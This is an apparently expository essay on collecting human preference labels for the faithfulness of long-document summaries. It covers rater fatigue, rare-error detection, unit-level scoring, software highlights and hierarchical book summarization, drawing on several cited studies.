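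A rater who is short of time can also hand the reading to a language model. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Mechanical Turk had used one when asked to summarize medical abstracts. A model saves more effort on writing a summary than on clicking a preference, but a long source makes the temptation stronger, and pasting in a report with two summaries takes a few seconds. The team would then be paying for human labels but training on labels from a model. Attention checks might not reveal this, because a current model would pass most of them.

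### Fatigue and rare errors

Raters don't necessarily make more mistakes when they work slowly. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to follow the same raters through a session and check whether they missed more errors towards the end. No published study appears to have done this for preference labels with the source on screen, so most of the evidence has to come from other tasks.

In the closest evidence, which concerns single summaries, raters sped up as they worked. Krishna and colleagues had annotators judge long summaries one small piece at a time. The median time per piece was 116 seconds over the first five pieces, but 41 seconds over all of them. The researchers attributed this to the annotators learning the story and where to look in it. They didn't report whether accuracy changed as the annotators sped up, so some of the speedup could be due to impatience, although overall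 accuracy in that experiment was above 90%.

Raters lose this familiarity when they switch to a new source. Giving them six comparisons on one report spares them from getting to know five new texts, in addition to the reading time in the formula. However, they spend an hour on one subject and may get bored with it.

The order of items can affect labels even when raters aren't tired. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found in three datasets that the label a worker gave an item was related to the label they gave the previous one. For example, a mediocre summary may look good after a terrible one. In preference labelling, both outputs in a pair follow the same previous item, so some of this effect should cancel out. It would still affect the separate accuracy scores that some projects collect. Shuffling the items separately for each rater keeps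 a single order from biasing all the raters' labels in the same way.

The best-known evidence on how accuracy changes over a working day comes from radiology. In *Long Radiology Workdays Reduce Detection and Accommodation Accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) had 40 radiologists and trainees look for fractures before and after a day of reading scans. Their average accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop is small, but the participants were trained to search for faults, and a miss in their job can harm a patient. Raters have less training and less at stake. They also read text rather than images, and nobody knows how well the figure applies to them.

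Rare errors are a separate problem, because people who seldom find anything tend to stop searching too early. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for a tool in cluttered pictures. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

How often raters encounter errors depends on whether they judge single sentences or compare whole summaries. Ding and colleagues reported errors in about 6% of GPT-5's summary sentences, which would affect 27% of summaries if errors are spread evenly. At that rate, a rater comparing whole summaries would find at least one unfaithful summary in about 47% of pairs, while a rater checking the same summaries sentence by sentence would answer "supported" about sixteen times for each error. If reading works like visual search, the sentence-by-sentence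 rater is more likely to stop looking carefully. Nobody seems to have tested this on summaries.

A team can make errors less rare by mixing in pairs in which one output contains a planted false statement. It would leave the labels for those pairs out of the training data. The planted pairs keep raters searching and give a running estimate of $c$, the chance that a rater exposes a fault. If the estimate drops late in a session, the sessions are too long. The planted pairs cost as much to label as any others, and a rater who learns to recognize planted errors may look only for errors of that kind.

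### Smaller units and partial checks

Judging a long summary in one go means holding many small verdicts in mind and somehow turning them into a number. Krishna and colleagues compared this with a finer method, in which annotators answer yes or no for each clause or similar unit. The summary's score is the share of supported units:

$$F_{\text{summ}} = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{summ}}|}\sum_{c \in C_{\text{summ}}} F_c, \qquad F_c \in \{0,1\}$$

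$C_{\text{summ}}$ is the set of units in the summary, and $F_c$ is 1 if the source supports unit $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. Annotators used each method to judge 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical articles, with three annotators per summary.

When annotators rated whole summaries of the stories, their scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 18.5 points out of 100. With the finer method, which averages yes-or-no judgments of single units, it was 6.8. For the biomedical articles, it fell from 11.8 to 7.3. Part of the drop comes from averaging many answers, which hides individual mistakes. But annotators also agreed fairly well on the single units, with a kappa of 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the articles. Both methods ranked the summarizing systems in nearly the same order.

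For the landlord post, the method would split Summary B into claims about the $900, the stain, its age and the photos. Three of the four are true, so B scores 75%, while the clumsy but accurate Summary A scores 100%. A team could turn these scores into a preference label by preferring the higher-scoring summary. But the method counts every claim equally, so a summary that gave the right amount but wrongly said the stain was in the hallway would also score 75%, although the tenant would mind that mistake much less.

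Rating smaller units makes ratings steadier but not quicker. At 41 seconds per unit, a summary with 20 units takes about 14 minutes, and a pair of summaries takes twice that. To reduce this time, Krishna and colleagues tried scoring each summary from a random selection of its units. Scores from half of the units ranked the summaries much as the full set did (Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was between 0.78 and 0.89), but disagreement between annotators rose by 30–40%. For the biomedical articles, rating 30% of the units or fewer was less consistent than rating whole summaries. Giving each annotator a different random selection worked better than giving them all the same one.

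Having each rater judge only half of a summary saves less time than it appears to, because the rater still has to know the source. The method also depends on errors being common. If a summary has one false unit, a rater who sees a random half of the units will not see the false one half the time. In the earlier model of one comparison, this cuts $c$ from 0.6 to 0.3, which leaves the labels only slightly in favour of the faithful output, even with no over-flagging. If three raters each saw a separate random half, all three would miss the false unit only one time in eight, but they would cost three times as much as one rater.

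Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that partial checking may fail when errors are few, but say this wasn't a problem in practice because the systems of the time made so many. That defence is weaker now, because the study used BART, LongT5 and similar systems from 2022 or earlier, and recent models get most sentences right.

When collecting preference labels, raters can use the differences between two responses to decide what to check in the source. If two summaries differ only in the sum the landlord wants, the rater needs to check only that. In *LongNovel*, two researchers used this approach on passages of up to about 100,000 tokens, comparing a summary with errors and one without against the novel, with no strict time limit. They agreed almost perfectly on which summaries contained errors (0.902). Agreement was lowest (0.82) for errors in the order of events, which require a rater to find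 two places in the book.

This task was easier than ordinary rating because every pair contained one bad summary by design. Two real outputs may differ in dozens of places, and raters can't find an error by comparing the outputs if both contain it, which could well happen with two samples from the same model. A shared error doesn't make the preference label wrong, because neither output is better on that point, but the model learns nothing about the error from that label.

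### Highlights and the passages they miss

Software can also do some of the searching. For each statement in a summary, it marks the source sentences that seem most relevant, and the rater starts with those. Two experiments have measured the effect, with apparently opposite results.

Krishna and colleagues changed 50 units in summaries of stories that were each about 5,200 words long, for instance by swapping a name or adding a "not". Annotators then judged these and 50 unchanged units with no highlights, with highlights from the best of eight automatic methods, or with highlights the researchers had chosen by hand.

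| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement (kappa) | Median seconds per unit | Median seconds, first five units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41.4 | 115.6 |
| Automatic | 92% | 0.64 | 48.2 | 84.6 |
| Chosen by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40.4 | 60.4 |

Highlights made almost no difference to accuracy or overall time, even when a person had picked them. In a questionnaire about model-written summaries, four of five annotators said highlights were useful only sometimes, mainly when the summary was mostly correct or copied the source nearly word for word. Most also said they had to read the whole document.

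Ernst and colleagues had four research students judge 76 summary sentences with and without highlights, and no student saw the same document twice. Highlights cut the average time per sentence by 30%, from 108 to 76 seconds, and accuracy rose from 78% to 82%.

Ernst and colleagues suggest that their highlights were better, since Krishna and colleagues' annotators had complained about the quality of theirs. But those complaints seem to concern the automatic highlights, and the hand-picked ones didn't help overall either. A likelier explanation is the number of judgements each person made per document. In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, highlights did help with the first five units, where the hand-picked ones nearly halved the time. After that, annotators knew the story well enough to find things themselves. Ernst and colleagues' students judged only two or three sentences per document,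 so they never reached that stage. On this reading, highlights would help more when a team collects one comparison per source than when it collects six.

The 30% also leaves out the work of making the highlights. Ernst and colleagues used trained workers to link each summary sentence to the transcript by hand. Earlier annotators had already found every error and written an explanation of it, which the interface showed to these workers. A team collecting new preference labels has no such explanations, and if it did, it wouldn't need raters to look for errors.

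In practice, a model would have to choose the highlights. Ernst and colleagues tested this with two annotators on 14 documents, using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Time per sentence again fell by more than a quarter, from 118 to 86 seconds, but accuracy fell too, from 77% to 68%. The samples in both tests were so small that a few sentences could account for the differences in accuracy. Still, neither this experiment nor Krishna and colleagues' found that automatic highlights improved accuracy. Krishna and colleagues' annotators were slightly slower with them and about as accurate as without them.

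Cruz Blandón and colleagues used highlights from a language model throughout. They cite Krishna and colleagues as showing that highlights help annotators do the task and agree with each other, but that experiment found nearly the opposite. Their own annotators agreed well, with a kappa between 0.70 and 0.88 on faithfulness, depending on the language. But these annotators also followed a flow chart for each decision, and their sources were only a few hundred words long, so their agreement is weak evidence about the effect of highlights.

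They also shortened the source itself, which was safer. They kept five of the about ten passages per question in the original dataset, which roughly halved the reading. They cut the passages before the models wrote their answers, so raters and models worked from the same five. If they had cut them afterwards, a model could have used a passage that its rater never saw.

Highlights cause harm when they leave out the passage that matters. Suppose a summary of a 40-page lease says that the tenant may keep a dog. The software highlights clause 12, which allows one cat or dog, but misses clause 31, which withdraws that permission for furnished flats like this one. The rater reads clause 12, sees that it matches and approves the statement without searching further. With no highlight, the rater would have had to look through the lease and might have found clause 31.

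Ernst and colleagues give a condition for highlights that would be safe to rely on:

$$I(g;\, D \setminus A^* \mid A^*) = 0$$

Here $g$ is the statement, $D$ is the source and $A^*$ is the highlighted part. $I$ is conditional mutual information, which measures how much someone who has read the highlights could still learn from the rest of the source. Highlighting only clause 12 fails the condition, because clause 31 would change the verdict. But a rater can't tell whether the condition holds without reading the rest of the source.

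Current methods often miss the relevant source sentences. The best automatic method that Krishna and colleagues tested put the right sentence among its top five only 68% of the time. Gemini found 69% of the sentences that people had linked to a statement. Invented statements are especially hard to match to the source because no passage mentions them. Among the unfaithful sentences that Ernst and colleagues classified, only 11% contradicted the source and 36% closely resembled something in it. For the remaining 53%, software could at most highlight the place where the information should have been, and sometimes there was no such place.

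The model of one comparison can illustrate how incomplete highlights distort the labels. Suppose raters catch 60% of faults and wrongly flag 20% of faithful outputs, so the faithful output wins 63% of the time. If they look only at highlights, and the highlights miss the crucial passage in 30% of cases, they catch only 42% of faults. They also wrongly flag more faithful outputs, say 30%, because they can't see the support for some true statements. The faithful output then wins only 48% of the time, so the labels slightly favour the unfaithful one.

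Krishna and colleagues advise telling annotators to read the whole source and not to rely on highlights alone. This is sound advice, but it gives up most of the time that highlights save. A faster compromise would be to have raters start from the highlights and read the full source for a random share of items, the same spot check as for votes on cited answers. The model that wrote the output should not choose the highlights, for the same reason that quotes chosen by the judged model are risky.

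### Judging a book from summaries of its parts

For a whole novel, even good highlights leave too much to read. Wu and colleagues wanted to train models to summarize books without paying anyone to read each one, so they split the task:

1. Software cut the book into passages of about 600 tokens (450 words), roughly 200 of them in an average book.
2. A model summarized each passage in up to 128 tokens, with summaries of earlier passages as context.
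3. Software joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarized the result.
4. The model repeated this, usually for two more levels, until a single summary covered the whole book.

Raters compared two summaries at a time from any level of this tree, judging each against the text it was written from. At the bottom level, that text was a passage of the book. At every other level, it was a series of model-written summaries. A rater comparing two summaries of the entire novel therefore read perhaps two pages of text, without reading any of the novel.

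Dividing the work into a tree of tasks saved a lot of time. Reading a whole book took over 12 hours and summarizing it took another hour, more than 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. Wu and colleagues calculated that in the time they spent on about 100,000 labels, they could have collected summaries of at most 2,000 books. This assumes one summary per reading. Collecting several comparisons per book would narrow the gap, but it would remain wide because each book takes over 12 hours to read.

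The drawback is that raters above the bottom level check faithfulness to the summaries below, which may themselves be wrong. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he means a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. At the next level, that sentence is part of the source, so a rater who follows the instructions should approve a summary that reports a marriage proposal, and a correct mention of a dance would look like a mistake.

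Suppose each of four levels garbles 5% of the facts that reach it. About 19% of the facts are then wrong at the top ($1 - 0.95^4$). The first three levels introduced about 14 of those 19 percentage points, so even the most careful rater at the top cannot see about three quarters of the errors.

Omissions carry over into higher-level summaries in the same way. A clue in a detective story may look trivial until the last chapter, so a summary of the early passage will probably leave it out. Raters at higher levels can't notice the omission, because the clue isn't in the text they are shown. Wu and colleagues give the similar example of love or resentment that builds slowly, through signs that are each too small to include in a chapter summary.

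Some of their results fit this account. Raters who had read the whole book scored its summary much lower than raters scored summaries at any single level. The most frequent and serious fault they reported was that one character's actions were credited to another. Raters also agreed less with each other when the input summaries made less sense. Training on tasks from the full tree was no better than training on the first few passages and their joint summary. The researchers offer several possible explanations, including noisy labels at the upper levels.

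To evaluate the final summaries, Wu and colleagues paid two people to read each of 40 popular books from 2020 in full, write a summary and rate the models' summaries. The readers agreed on the relative quality of the models' summaries nearly 80% of the time. On average, the best model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones, although over 5% of the model's scored 6 out of 7. It is sensible to use cheap labels for training and a small number of expensive ones for testing, because the expensive labels can expose faults that the cheap ones reward.

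Wu and colleagues also describe a version they would have preferred, in which raters judge the summary against the book itself, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid and opening the text whenever something looks contradictory or confusing. They decided against it partly because it would have made the raters' work harder and partly because their models could take in only 2,048 tokens. Models can now read whole novels, so the second problem has largely gone. But as with links on voting sites, raters would open the book only when something looked wrong, so they could miss a plausible error, such as a wrongly reported marriage proposal in *Pride and Prejudice*.

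### Raters who have already read the book

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired people who had already read the books, so they didn't have to pay for reading time. They chose 26 books published in 2023 and 2024, which models were unlikely to have seen in training. They split the models' summaries into single claims, and the readers judged 3,158 of these for faithfulness. The work cost about $5,200, or $200 per book and $1.65 per claim. At $15 an hour, the lowest rate that Krishna and colleagues paid, 12 hours of reading would have added $180 per book and nearly doubled the cost.

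These readers could catch errors that most of the other remedies would miss. Most of the unfaithful claims concerned events or the state of a character, and disproving them generally took indirect reasoning over the story. If a summary says that a woman forgave her brother, the book may have no sentence saying she didn't, only a dozen scenes in which she avoids him. Highlighting software would have nothing obvious to mark, and a summary of the chapter might leave out those scenes, but someone who has read the book would recognize the error at once.

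Raters who read a novel months ago remember the plot better than the details, and may confidently approve a wrong date or a swapped minor character. Their memory is a better check on a summary's broad claims than on its names and numbers, which they still need to look up in a searchable copy of the text. Combining memory and search would cover more than either does alone, in a fraction of the time it takes to read the novel again.

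The approach also limits which texts a team can collect labels for. It works for popular books, and might extend to well-known films or court rulings that many lawyers have studied. But most texts that people want summarized, such as a meeting transcript, a patient's records or last week's internal report, have been read only by the people who wrote them or work with them. A company might ask those people to label a few pairs, but their time usually costs more than a rater's. Even for popular books, people who chose to read one probably liked its genre, and their taste in summaries may differ from other people's.
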